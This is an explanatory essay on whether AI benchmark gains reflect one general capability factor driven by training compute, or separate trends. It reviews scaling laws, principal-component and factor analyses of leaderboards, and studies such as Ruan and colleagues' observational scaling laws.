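# Does one scaling factor explain AI capability gains, or do benchmarks follow separate trends?

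## The question and the measurements behind it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that AI researchers use to compare models. One consists of graduate-level science questions, another of bugs to fix in real software, and others test how well a model understands video. Large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, tend to improve on nearly all of them at once. When Google released Gemini 3 in late 2025, it published a table of nineteen diverse benchmarks on which the model led the field. Such tables are now routine. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examines why a single number per model predicts most of the scores rather well when the tests supposedly measure different things.

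Forecasters often go further and attribute that number to a single input, usually training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits benchmark accuracy directly to training FLOP and presents ability as "a direct and measurable consequence of scale". *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) applies similar reasoning to the time horizon, the testing organisation METR's measure of how long humans take to do the software tasks that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and the paper attributes this trend largely to growth in compute. In its model, compute contributes both through training and through the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so the time horizon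 grows more slowly if compute growth slows.

### Three claims

People who reason this way usually run three claims together:

- **The correlation claim:** scores correlate across models, so one number per model summarises most of them.
- **The compute claim:** training compute determines that number.
- **The equal-rates claim:** different abilities improve at the same rate over time.

Benchmark scores can correlate for reasons other than compute. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained a model, Chinchilla, with the same compute budget as an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and was trained on more than four times as much text. It did better on a large range of tasks, including MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions across academic subjects, where it scored 67.5%, more than seven points above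 Gopher. Scores rose together from Gopher to Chinchilla, as the correlation claim predicts, even though compute stayed the same.

More compute can also improve every ability but improve some faster than others. For *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025), Held, Hall and colleagues trained 255 small models on budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP with the same training recipe, so scale was the main thing that varied. On one of their three training datasets, the models' error on science and engineering questions fell from 2.45 to 1.56 over that range, while error on humanities questions fell from 3.16 to 1.61, nearly closing the gap. A power law fitted through those end points has an exponent of about 0.10 for science and engineering and 0.15 for the humanities.

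Gaps in performance do not always close with more compute. Held and colleagues also measured error on regional varieties of written English. As compute increased, the gap between Canadian and American English narrowed, while Nigerian and Sri Lankan English fell further behind American English, even though error fell for all four. The rate at which error fell with compute tracked the number of English speakers online in each country (a correlation of 0.82 to 0.84), which suggests that the training data determined that rate.

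Scores on two benchmarks can also be highly correlated and still improve at different rates. If every new model gains two points on one test for each point it gains on another, the scores correlate perfectly, but those on the first test rise twice as fast. Researchers call two abilities decoupled when they diverge by more than a shared factor would predict. This example does not qualify, because a shared factor with a different weight for each test predicts the whole divergence.

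### Training compute and loss

The standard estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) times the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). The factor of six comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the model processes the token, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more operations. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the estimate is 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. For Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, it is 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP, which is the same amount of compute to within the accuracy of the estimate.

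This compute most directly improves pretraining loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token of unseen text, before any later training. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts loss by the same fraction. Their exponent was about 0.05, which implies a cut of about 11%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, adds a floor that no amount of compute removes and notes that the slope differs between experimental regimes. It treats the law as a local empirical model, which is much weaker than a law of nature.

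Total compute does not fix the loss on its own, because the split between parameters and tokens matters too. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula to more than 400 models:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. E is the floor, the second term is the penalty for a model that is too small, and the third is the penalty for too little training. A developer can work out how to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and data by minimising the sum. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of any increase into size. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion. They traced part of the disagreement to a fixed training schedule in the earlier experiments, which made short runs look worse than they could have been.

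Developers now often depart from that optimum on purpose. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models trained far beyond this ratio because small models are cheap to run. Two models trained with equal compute can therefore differ in loss because their developers had different goals. This is one reason to compare models within a family (different sizes from one developer, trained with the same recipe and data) before comparing across families. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) argues that families differ in how efficiently they convert compute into capability.

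Predicting a benchmark score from loss takes another step, and the test's format affects it. Held and colleagues predicted loss from compute, then accuracy from loss using an S-shaped curve. When they posed MMLU in the usual way, with the model choosing a letter, scale explained only 28% of the variance in loss on the answers. Scoring the full text of each option along with its letter raised that to 61% and barely lowered accuracy, so some of the irregularity in benchmark trends comes from formatting.

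### Why "compute" now names several inputs

Until about 2024, nearly all training compute went into pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining grew by a factor of a million from GPT-1 to GPT-4, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. Developers have since moved much of their effort to reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage that rewards a model for outputs that score well on tasks.

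The move to more reinforcement learning (RL) after pretraining meant that models with more training compute were no longer always more capable. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 used less compute, although it did better on many useful tasks, including coding and search. By that account, pretraining had typically used a hundred times as much compute as everything after it, so a developer could multiply the smaller share several times over while adding little to the total. Epoch AI estimates that the new RL methods gave the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining, though the figure varies by benchmark. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* describes a later coding model that used more compute after pretraining than during it. The model has the same pretrained base as its predecessor but received twenty times more RL. If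 the six-times rule counts only the base model's parameters and tokens, it assigns both versions the same compute.

RL also complicates the equal-rates claim, because developers have to choose which tasks to reward. Pretraining on general text offers no such obvious way to target one ability at a time. How much RL on code improves legal reasoning, for example, has to be measured, since it can't be inferred from total FLOP.

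Models also use compute after training, when they answer. They can use more of it by writing out a longer chain of reasoning, checking their work or making several attempts. *More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports tests of agents at many token budgets. On cybersecurity tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the estimated time horizon of the best models from about 2 hours to about 14. (AISI's horizon is for 80% success, which is stricter than METR's 50%.) Newer models gained more from the larger budget, so the trend across a year of releases was about 60% steeper. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. The measured rate of progress in an ability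 therefore depends partly on the tester's token budget, much more so for hacking than for medical questions.

Even a careful total of a model's training compute leaves things out. A large model may generate training data for a small one, and Epoch AI notes that it is unclear whether the small model's total should include the large model's training. Epoch AI also estimates that final training runs are a small share of research compute at the three companies it examined, and that much of the rest goes to experiments. The relationship a forecaster finds between capability and compute may therefore be a relationship between capability and research budgets.

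### From many scores to few numbers

The correlation claim rests on statistical methods that compress a table of scores. The table below gives percentage scores for four invented models on three invented tests. The last two columns contain summaries calculated from those scores.

| Model | Maths | Coding | Law | PC1 score | IRT ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 25 | 30 | −41 | −1.0 |
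| B | 35 | 35 | 65 | −14 | −0.4 |
| C | 50 | 70 | 60 | +12 | +0.2 |
| D | 80 | 70 | 85 | +43 | +1.2 |

The first principal component (PC1) is the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance across models. With each test's average subtracted from its scores, the best weights here are 0.55 for maths, 0.61 for coding and 0.58 for law. PC1 then captures 85% of the variance. The other 15% includes differences such as model B's strength in law, where its PC1 score implies about 52% but it scored 65%. A second component would capture much of the remaining variance. In the textbook chapter *Factor Models*, Shalizi (2016) stresses that all of this is algebra, which summarises the data without assuming anything about what produced them.

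Factor analysis adds such an assumption. It models each score as a hidden factor times a weight, called a loading, plus noise specific to that test. With a single general factor, the correlation between two tests must equal the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.92 for maths, 0.87 for coding and 0.84 for law reproduce the correlations in the table, but this doesn't test the model, because three loadings have only three correlations to match. Four tests give six correlations for four loadings, so the model can fail. Charles Spearman proposed this model in 1904 to explain why schoolchildren's grades in different subjects rise and fall together. His data fit the model well enough, and he concluded that a general intelligence must exist. Shalizi calls this inference fallacious, and results from larger batteries of tests later did not fit the pattern.

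Inferring a single underlying ability from a dominant general factor is a fallacy, because any set of positively correlated tests has such a factor as a matter of algebra. *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), an essay on human intelligence, demonstrates this by simulation. Across a thousand sets of random positive correlations among five imaginary tests, a single factor described 47% of the variance on average. The essay also revives an argument that Godfrey Thomson made in the 1910s. Suppose each person has thousands of independent abilities and each test draws on a few hundred of them at random. Tests that share abilities will correlate, and a general factor will appear although no general ability exists. The same logic applies to AI benchmarks, but the simulated percentages do not carry over directly. The share shrinks as tests are added (to 43% with six), while Epoch AI's first component captures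 about half the variance over many more.

Epoch AI draws much the same distinction for language models. In the "deep" world its essay describes, one underlying ability governs performance on every task, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate, and developers work on each of them because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores look about the same in both worlds. That seems right, so even a well-established correlation claim cannot settle the other two claims.

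Item response theory (IRT) starts from the chance of success on a test:

P(success) = logistic(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the test's difficulty and a is its slope. The logistic function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, the probability of success is 50%. With a slope of 1, it rises to 88% when ability is two units above difficulty, and to 98% when ability is four units above. The same two-unit gain therefore adds 38 points in the middle of the range but 10 near the top, where the test saturates. Converting scores to logits (the logarithm of the odds of success) removes this compression. With every slope fixed at 1, the scores in the invented table give the abilities in its last column, and law is the easiest test by about half a unit.

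Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and the Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same approach. Epoch AI compares a model's ability number to a chess player's Elo rating, and benchmarks to rated puzzles. The method can place two models on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as scores from other models link the benchmarks. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, so Ho and colleagues fixed both by reference to one benchmark. They used a single number for simplicity and acknowledge that it does not cleanly capture capability.

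### One line or several

A forecaster who accepts all three claims needs only one trend line. Ho and colleagues drew one through the leading models, plotting it against time because their method does not use compute. The line rose by 0.55 units a year and, extended to October 2028, gave a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. They warn that the extrapolation ignores whatever drives the trend. That omission matters most if chip supply tightens. A forecaster who accepts the compute claim would then expect progress on every ability to slow, while one who accepts only the correlation claim would first want to know whether better data or training methods could drive gains instead.

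If compute matters but abilities improve with it at different rates, a forecaster can keep compute as the single input and fit a separate curve for each ability. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this for six benchmarks in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, using mostly openly available models. For each benchmark, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at a given pretraining compute, then checked whether the limit held for later releases. It held to within two percentage points on four benchmarks, which covered knowledge and several kinds of reasoning. On hard mathematics the limit kept rising, so a curve fitted to older models would have underestimated later scores. They counted only the compute used to pretrain the base model, so the results don't show whether mathematics improved independently of compute or because of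 compute spent on reinforcement learning.

If progress in each ability depends on whether developers choose to invest in it, even a separate curve for each ability against total compute would be the wrong way to forecast it. A forecaster would have to ask how much developers are spending on training data and RL tasks for each ability, and whether they plan to continue.

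## Compute and a shared capability score across about 100 open models

The best early case for a shared factor tied to compute came from open models, because their developers published enough about size and training data for outsiders to estimate the compute. In 2024, Ruan and colleagues assembled 77 such models from 21 families, then added 20 newer ones to test their predictions. The study is now dated, because its newest models are from the summer of 2024, before heavy RL changed what developers could get out of a given amount of pretraining. But later researchers have kept much of its structure, and its two main equations are the easiest starting point for understanding their disagreements.

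### From eight benchmarks to three components

The 77 were base models, which come straight from pretraining and have not yet learned to follow instructions. Ruan and colleagues collected each model's scores on eight benchmarks, mostly from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking hosted by the company Hugging Face. They then extracted principal components from the table of scores. PC1 captured nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three components together captured 96.7%. Each component weights the benchmarks differently:

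| Benchmark | Content | PC1 | PC2 | PC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School maths problems | 0.55 | 0.43 | −0.35 |
| MMLU | Exam questions | 0.45 | 0.12 | −0.32 |
| HellaSwag | Completing everyday scenarios | 0.38 | −0.62 | 0.10 |
| HumanEval | Writing short programs | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| ARC-C | School science | 0.34 | −0.30 | 0.04 |
| Winogrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 0.24 | −0.30 | 0.00 |
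| XWinograd | Similar puzzles in several languages | 0.21 | −0.19 | 0.09 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.08 | 0.19 | −0.27 |

All the PC1 weights are positive, so PC1 is a weighted average of the scores, and Ruan and colleagues interpret it as general capability. They call PC2 reasoning. A model with a high PC2 does better on maths and coding (GSM8K and HumanEval), and worse on common sense (HellaSwag), than its PC1 would predict. PC3, which they call programming, depends mostly on HumanEval.

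The weights depend partly on how the data were prepared. The scores were centred but not rescaled, so benchmarks on which models differ widely count for more. TruthfulQA has almost no weight in PC1, so PC1 can describe four-fifths of the variance without reflecting a benchmark on which larger models often did worse. In the Pythia family, from the non-profit EleutherAI, TruthfulQA scores fell from 48% to 33% as models grew from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, while HellaSwag scores rose from 27% to 70%.

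### Equal compute, unequal capability

The first equation relates the components to training compute:

S = θ_f · log(C) + ν_f

S is a model's three component scores, C is its training compute and f is its family. For each component, θ_f gives the rate at which the family's score rises with compute, and ν_f gives its starting level. A family can therefore gain general capability quickly and programming ability slowly. Even this early case for a shared factor did not depend on the claim that all components improve at the same rate.

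The equation fits PC1 well. A straight line explained at least 94% of the variance in each of the 12 families that Ruan and colleagues plotted. PC2 and PC3 also tracked compute within families, though less closely. But the slope of the line varies widely between families. A tenfold increase in compute added 0.13 to PC1 in Meta's OPT family and 0.52 in Llama-2, a later Meta family.

Take Qwen1.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and BLOOM, from an open research collaboration called BigScience. If x is the base-10 logarithm of compute in units of 10^21 FLOP, their fitted lines are:

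Qwen1.5: PC1 = 0.43x − 0.52

BLOOM: PC1 = 0.17x − 0.47

At 10^23 FLOP, x is 2, so the lines give scores of 0.34 for Qwen1.5 and −0.13 for BLOOM. A Qwen1.5 model could reach −0.13 with about 8 × 10^21 FLOP, a twelfth of the compute. BLOOM would need nearly 600 times more compute to reach 0.34, but this is far beyond the largest BLOOM model, so that figure is not a reliable estimate. The two ratios differ because the lines have different slopes, so no fixed multiplier converts one family's compute into the other's.

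Real models with similar compute show the same thing, and they differ in more than overall level. These scores are percentages from the data that Ruan and colleagues collected:

| Model | Compute (10^21 FLOP) | MMLU | HellaSwag | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-66B | 71 | 27 | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-2B | 72 | 42 | 72 | 23 |
| Llama-13B | 78 | 48 | 81 | 16 |
| Llama-2-7B | 84 | 44 | 78 | 13 |
| StarCoderBase | 93 | 32 | 47 | 34 |

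OPT-66B scores barely above the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU. It has 66 billion parameters but was trained on fewer than three tokens per parameter, so part of its inefficiency comes from the poor split between model size and data that Hoffmann and colleagues had identified. StarCoderBase, a model trained on code, has the highest HumanEval score and by far the lowest HellaSwag score. "Efficiency" describes that difference poorly, because its developers used their compute to build coding ability instead.

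Microsoft's Phi models were the most extreme outliers. Phi-1.5 matched Llama-2-7B on MMLU with about a seventieth of the estimated compute. Ruan and colleagues suspect that this estimate is misleading, because other models generated much of Phi's training text and the six-times rule leaves out the compute used to generate it.

Compute predicts PC1 well within a model family and much less well between families. Still, when Ruan and colleagues plotted all families together, most models fell along a clear trend. Compute alone also predicted average scores on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, reasonably well, possibly because averaging over many tasks removes noise.

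Some of the variation in slopes is probably a measurement artefact. Every Pythia and OPT model in the data, from the smallest to the largest, scored close to the guessing rate on MMLU. MMLU has the second-largest weight in PC1, so these families were unlikely to show a steep slope, even if their models were improving in ways that MMLU was too hard to detect.

### Predicting harder tasks

The second equation takes a model from its components to its accuracy on a new task:

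accuracy = logistic(β · S + α)

Each task has its own weights β and constant α, which are the same for every model family, so once S is known, the family makes no further difference.

Ruan and colleagues tested this by fitting the equation to weak models and predicting strong ones. They usually split the models at the compute of Llama-2-7B, which left 47 for fitting and 30 for testing. Earlier researchers had called four of the tasks emergent because the ability to do them seemed to appear suddenly in large models. For the two arithmetic tasks, Ruan and colleagues made the test harder by lowering the cutoff to a quarter of the usual compute and dropping GSM8K from the inputs. The table converts their results into typical errors in percentage points (the square root of the mean squared error).

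| Task | Predicting from compute | Predicting from the components |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
| Answering questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

They also published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against the 20 newer models, which included Llama-3.1-405B. The forecasts held up well on the four tasks above. On GSM8K, forecasts for models that answered without writing out their reasoning were less accurate, but they still beat forecasts based on compute.

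To test forecasts for agents, models that act over many steps, Ruan and colleagues held out the top tenth of models on two benchmarks. The typical error was 1.5 points on AgentBench and 6 on AgentBoard. These results are limited evidence because the held-out models were only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, and only GPT-4 on AgentBoard. When they held out a fifth of the models on AgentBench, the forecasts were somewhat too low.

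All the successful predictions use benchmark scores, not compute, to predict other benchmark scores. They support the correlation claim but are not evidence for or against the compute claim. This is easy to miss because the charts' horizontal axis is in "Llama-2-equivalent FLOPs", the compute a Llama-2 model would need to match a given model's predicted ability on the task. That can be very different from the compute the developer actually used. In July 2024, Ruan and colleagues clarified that the predictions rest on benchmark scores.

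The predictions also needed more than PC1. A component that accounts for little of the variance in a set of benchmarks can still matter a lot for a task outside it. PC1 had the largest coefficient for unscrambling words, at 6.7, but for three-digit subtraction the coefficient was 6.0 on PC1 and 39.6 on PC3. PC3 varies much less between models, so the raw coefficients exaggerate its importance, but using three components gave the most reliable predictions across tasks. AgentBoard scores depended mainly on HumanEval and GSM8K, with a slightly negative weight on MMLU.

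The prompt also affected how fast scores improved with compute. On GSM8K, the logit of accuracy rose by 1.09 for each tenfold increase in Llama-2-equivalent compute. When the prompt included worked examples with written-out reasoning, it rose by 2.04, almost twice as fast, for the same models and questions.

### Separating size from data

Later researchers put scale inside the statistical model of abilities. In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) argue that Ruan and colleagues' approach is hard to interpret and predicts poorly because it needs a separate scaling coefficient for each pair of model family and benchmark. That seems a little harsh, since Ruan and colleagues' two equations imply a slope for each pair but derive all the slopes from three numbers per family and three per task.

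Cai and colleagues simplify in a different place. For each skill, they write:

skill = α_f + β₁ log(size) + β₂ log(data) + β₃ log(size) log(data)

Each family has its own starting level α_f, but all families share the same slopes. Model size and training data are separate inputs, so two models with equal compute can have different skills even within one family. A logistic curve with a floor for guessing converts skills into scores, which addresses the problem with weak models on MMLU.

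They fitted this to 285 models from 170 families on 12 benchmarks. A standard criterion that penalises extra parameters improved sharply up to three skills and levelled off after four, so they used four and tied each to one benchmark. These are the slopes at one billion parameters and one trillion tokens:

| Skill | Benchmark that defines it | Slope on size | Slope on data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | MATH | 0.43 | 0.77 |
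| Instruction following | IFEval | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Common sense | HellaSwag | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| Logic and language | BBH | 0.66 | 0.45 |

More data improves mathematics more than other abilities, and common sense gains the most from larger models. The claim that abilities improve at equal rates does not hold here, even though the slopes are the same for every model family.

The estimates can also be used to compare scale with everything else that distinguishes families. Cai and colleagues measure each skill in units that give families' starting levels a standard deviation of 1. At a trillion training tokens, being one standard deviation above average in common sense is equivalent to a 3.3-fold increase in model size. The same advantage is equivalent to a tenfold increase in mathematics and about a 190-fold increase in instruction following. The last figure is probably so high because they count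 instruction-tuned versions as separate families, but it still illustrates how little pretraining scale matters for an ability that developers mostly add afterwards.

The best split of a fixed compute budget between model size and data therefore depends on the skill. With 6.4 × 10^22 FLOP, the fitted optimum is 0.7 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens for mathematics, but 71 billion parameters and 0.15 trillion tokens for common sense. The direction of this difference is more believable than the amounts, and neither model is worth training. The second would see about two tokens per parameter, compared with Chinchilla's 20. The amounts are extreme because doubling model size under a fixed budget means halving the data. If the slopes for size and data are nearly constant, the optimum always favors the one with the larger slope and lands at the edge of the permitted range. Hoffmann and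 colleagues' formula avoids this because its penalty for too little data grows as data shrinks.

Even the direction of the training-data effect may only partly reflect the quantity of data. The sample has fewer than two models per family on average, so the slope on training data comes largely from comparing families. If newer families trained on both more tokens and more mathematics, the slope would include some of the effect of that mathematics. Training runs that vary one input at a time can separate the effects of quantity and content.

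The model forecast benchmark scores well. Cai and colleagues withheld language models such as Llama-3-70B and Qwen-2-72B, kept smaller models from the same families, and computed 95% prediction intervals for the withheld scores. Nearly all the intervals contained the real scores, although those for two reasoning benchmarks, GPQA and MuSR, were wide.

### Is the general factor just model size?

Factor analyses that leave out scale produce one dominant dimension, as do the principal components of Ruan and colleagues. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, Kearns (2025) argues that this dimension is a stand-in for model size.

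Kearns's alternative is a factor model in which each capability depends on the logarithm of parameter count plus a residual. Kearns fitted a version with five capabilities to the scores of 4,395 Open LLM Leaderboard models on 19 BBH tasks, after applying a logit-like transformation that accounts for guessing.

The fit was good by the usual conventions, with a comparative fit index of 0.978, where 1 is perfect and 0.95 counts as excellent. Leaving out size raised the index slightly, to 0.984, but including size gave better results on two criteria that penalize complexity.

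In a plain factor model of the raw scores, one factor explained 72% of the shared variance. Kearns's model, which transforms the scores and includes model size, had 41%, 36% and 14% for its three largest factors. A factor model of the transformed scores without size, also in the thesis, gave 41%, 37% and 14%, so the transformation broke up the dominant factor and adding size changed almost nothing. This undermines Kearns's conclusion that the general factor was an illusion. The three factors also all rise with parameter count, and the model allows them to correlate, so they may still have a common cause.

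In Kearns's thesis, the average correlation between the 19 tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that parameter count predicts, so most of the tendency of scores to rise together remains among models of the same size. Parameter count is a crude measure of scale, and real compute figures might explain more, but size alone does not fully explain the shared factor.

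Kearns also tested predictions on tasks left out of the fit, using the bottom 80% of scores to predict the top 20%. The average squared error, on the transformed scale, was 1.16 for Kearns's model, 1.47 for the principal components and 3.56 for parameter count alone. The difference between the first two is not significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it comes from a single task, on ordering events in time. Both predicted far better than parameter count, which is consistent with Ruan and colleagues' finding for compute.

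### Whether the fits show that compute is the cause

A straight line within a family is weaker evidence than its R² suggests. The Llama-2 line fits almost perfectly, but it includes only three models. Meta trained all three on two trillion tokens, so compute in that family is parameter count times a constant, and the fit cannot separate the effect of compute from that of parameter count. Extrapolating from a single family is also unreliable. When Ruan and colleagues used single families to predict the performance of larger models from compute, the forecasts based on Qwen1.5 and OPT were each accurate on one task and poor on another.

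There is still a good argument that scale causes capability gains within a model family. Developers choose the model sizes in advance and train the models on much the same data with much the same recipe, which is close to an experiment. If the larger models consistently score higher, scale is the obvious explanation. This supports the claim that more scale produces more capability with a given recipe, but it doesn't show that compute explains why one family beats another. Newer families tend to have both more compute and better data, so a trend across families will overstate the effect of compute.

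CodeLlama shows how much the choice of training data matters. Meta made CodeLlama-7B by training Llama-2-7B further, mainly on code, which raised its total compute by about a quarter. Its HumanEval score rose from 13% to 34%, while MMLU fell from 44% to 31% and HellaSwag from 78% to 61%. On the fitted lines, PC1, the shared capability score, fell by about 0.2 despite the extra compute.

The data also leave out the models forecasters now care about most. Ruan and colleagues analysed GPT-4 and Claude 2 and found similar components, but the models' developers had not published training compute, so nobody could test the first equation on them. Cai and colleagues relied on the same public leaderboard, as did Kearns, and it closed in March 2025. Its organisers said its benchmarks no longer captured progress in reasoning and agentic work.

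Zhang and colleagues extended the record to open models released up to March 2026, including ones with much more training after pretraining. Base models with more compute often scored lower than ones with less. The best scores that developers reached after further training rose much more consistently with pretraining compute. For later models, limits that varied with compute had about a fifth less error than a flat limit.

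They also found that further training improves some abilities more than others. Base models already scored close to the best further-trained models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but far below them on hard mathematics and instruction following. Pretraining compute therefore predicts a model's knowledge better than it predicts the abilities that developers now work on most after pretraining.

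## Factor analyses of leaderboards: how many dimensions they find

Most researchers who study the structure of AI ability have no compute figures, so they analyse the scores alone. They ask how many underlying abilities, or factors, it takes to explain why a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on others. Their answers range from one to eight. These answers differ mostly because the researchers choose different models, benchmarks and statistical rules, so the number of factors is weak evidence about how language models work.

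Nearly all of these analyses start from the observation that every test in a set correlates positively with every other. Intelligence researchers call this pattern a positive manifold, and Spearman used it to infer general intelligence in people.

### Seven studies

In *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, including reasoning and language comprehension. The factors had different relationships with model size, which is evidence against a single underlying ability.

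*Evidence of Interrelated Cognitive-like Capabilities in Large Language Models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) used a much larger sample, with 591 models and 12 tests. It found a general factor, which explained about 66% of the variance, and a narrower one that combined knowledge with reading and writing. Scores on both factors rose with parameter count, with diminishing returns. Ilić and Gignac left open whether the general factor reflects intelligence or achievement, as an exam result partly reflects what a student has studied.

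Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2024) built *metabench*, a shorter benchmark, by using the answers of more than 5,000 models to find the most informative questions in six existing benchmarks. Less than 3% of the questions were enough to reconstruct the full scores closely. The abilities they estimated from those questions had one common factor, which correlated above 0.9 with the total score.

More recent studies disagree on the number of factors. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) ran 60 models on 44 tasks and kept eight factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found one factor across ten widely used benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) also found one but argued that it is weakening. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures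 and preferred one with a general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Method | Factors | Variance explained | Relation to model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Factor analysis | 3 | High (all three) | Differs between factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Confirmatory factor analysis | 1 general, 1 narrower | 66% (general) | Positive, diminishing |
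| Kipnis and colleagues | Over 5,000 | 6 | IRT, then factor analysis | 1 | – | – |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Principal axis factoring | 8 | At least 85% (all eight) | – |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Principal axis factoring | 1 | 75% | – |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal components | 1 | 90%, or 77% without the time trend | – |
| Hardy and colleagues | 4,287 | 6 | Confirmatory factor analysis of single questions | 1 general, 6 specific | – | Strong for the general factor |

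The percentages in the table are not directly comparable. Principal components summarise all the variance in the scores, including noise specific to one test, whereas principal axis factoring covers only the variance that tests share. The number of tests matters too. If K tests all correlate with each other at r, PC1 captures this share of the variance:

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

With a correlation of 0.5, that is 75% for two tests but 55% for ten.

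### The comparison with people

In people, the first component typically captures 40% to 60% of the variance in scores on a set of cognitive tests, according to Krakauer. The figures for language models are higher, but this doesn't show that models have intelligence that is more general than people's. Unlike human test-takers, models are built to improve on earlier versions. Developers also train them on overlapping text and often work towards known benchmarks. All of this can raise the correlations between scores.

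Intelligence researchers have evidence for a general factor besides its size. Krakauer cites work in which independently constructed sets of tests gave general factors that correlated above 0.95. The factor also predicts people's school attainment and job performance, but researchers disagree about whether it corresponds to a real mental capacity.

The general factor in Krakauer's AI data depends much more on the choice of tests. The weight of HumanEval, a programming benchmark, in PC1 fell from 0.45 to 0.20 when Krakauer added a sixth benchmark, MMLU-Pro, to the original five. Only nine models had scores on all six benchmarks, compared with 19 on the original five, so the change in models may explain the drop as much as the extra test does.

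### When unrelated skills rise together

Scores on different benchmarks can correlate across AI models because they all rise with release date. In the same way, vocabulary correlates with shoe size among children aged five to sixteen because both increase with age.

Take two unrelated skills that both improve as new models come out. A model's score on each skill is the sum of a date effect, which is the same for both, and independent noise. If date contributes a variance of 4 and noise contributes 0.5, the correlation between the skills is:

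4 / (4 + 0.5) = 0.89

PC1 then captures (1 + 0.89) / 2, or 94% of the variance. If the sample includes only models released at about the same time, so that date contributes a variance of 0.1, the correlation falls to 0.1 / 0.6, or 0.17, and PC1 captures 58%. The skills are the same in both samples, and only the spread of release dates has changed. PC1 captures half the variance of two equally variable tests even when they are uncorrelated, so 58% is only slightly above the minimum.

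Krakauer checked for this effect in real models by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysing what was left. Release date explained from 47% of the variance on GSM8K, a school maths benchmark, to 72% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. After this correction, PC1's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and the average correlation between benchmarks was still 0.71. In the invented example, the same correction would leave no correlation.

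So release date inflates the first component, but something else also makes scores rise together. Scale is one possible cause, because developers often release a small, cheap model alongside a large one, and the small one tends to do worse on nearly everything. Subtracting a trend over time doesn't remove that difference. The estimate is also rough, because with only 19 models, a correlation of 0.71 between two benchmarks has a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.9.

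The benchmarks behind this dominant first component improved at very different rates. MATH scores rose by 34 percentage points a year and MMLU scores by 9, though part of that gap may be due to MMLU scores nearing their ceiling.

### Is the general factor weakening?

The "fall" in Krakauer's title is the drop in the share of variance that PC1 captured across five benchmarks. The share was 92% among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 77% among seven models from April to September 2024. Krakauer attributes the drop to specialisation and argues that each period is too short for a trend over time to explain it.

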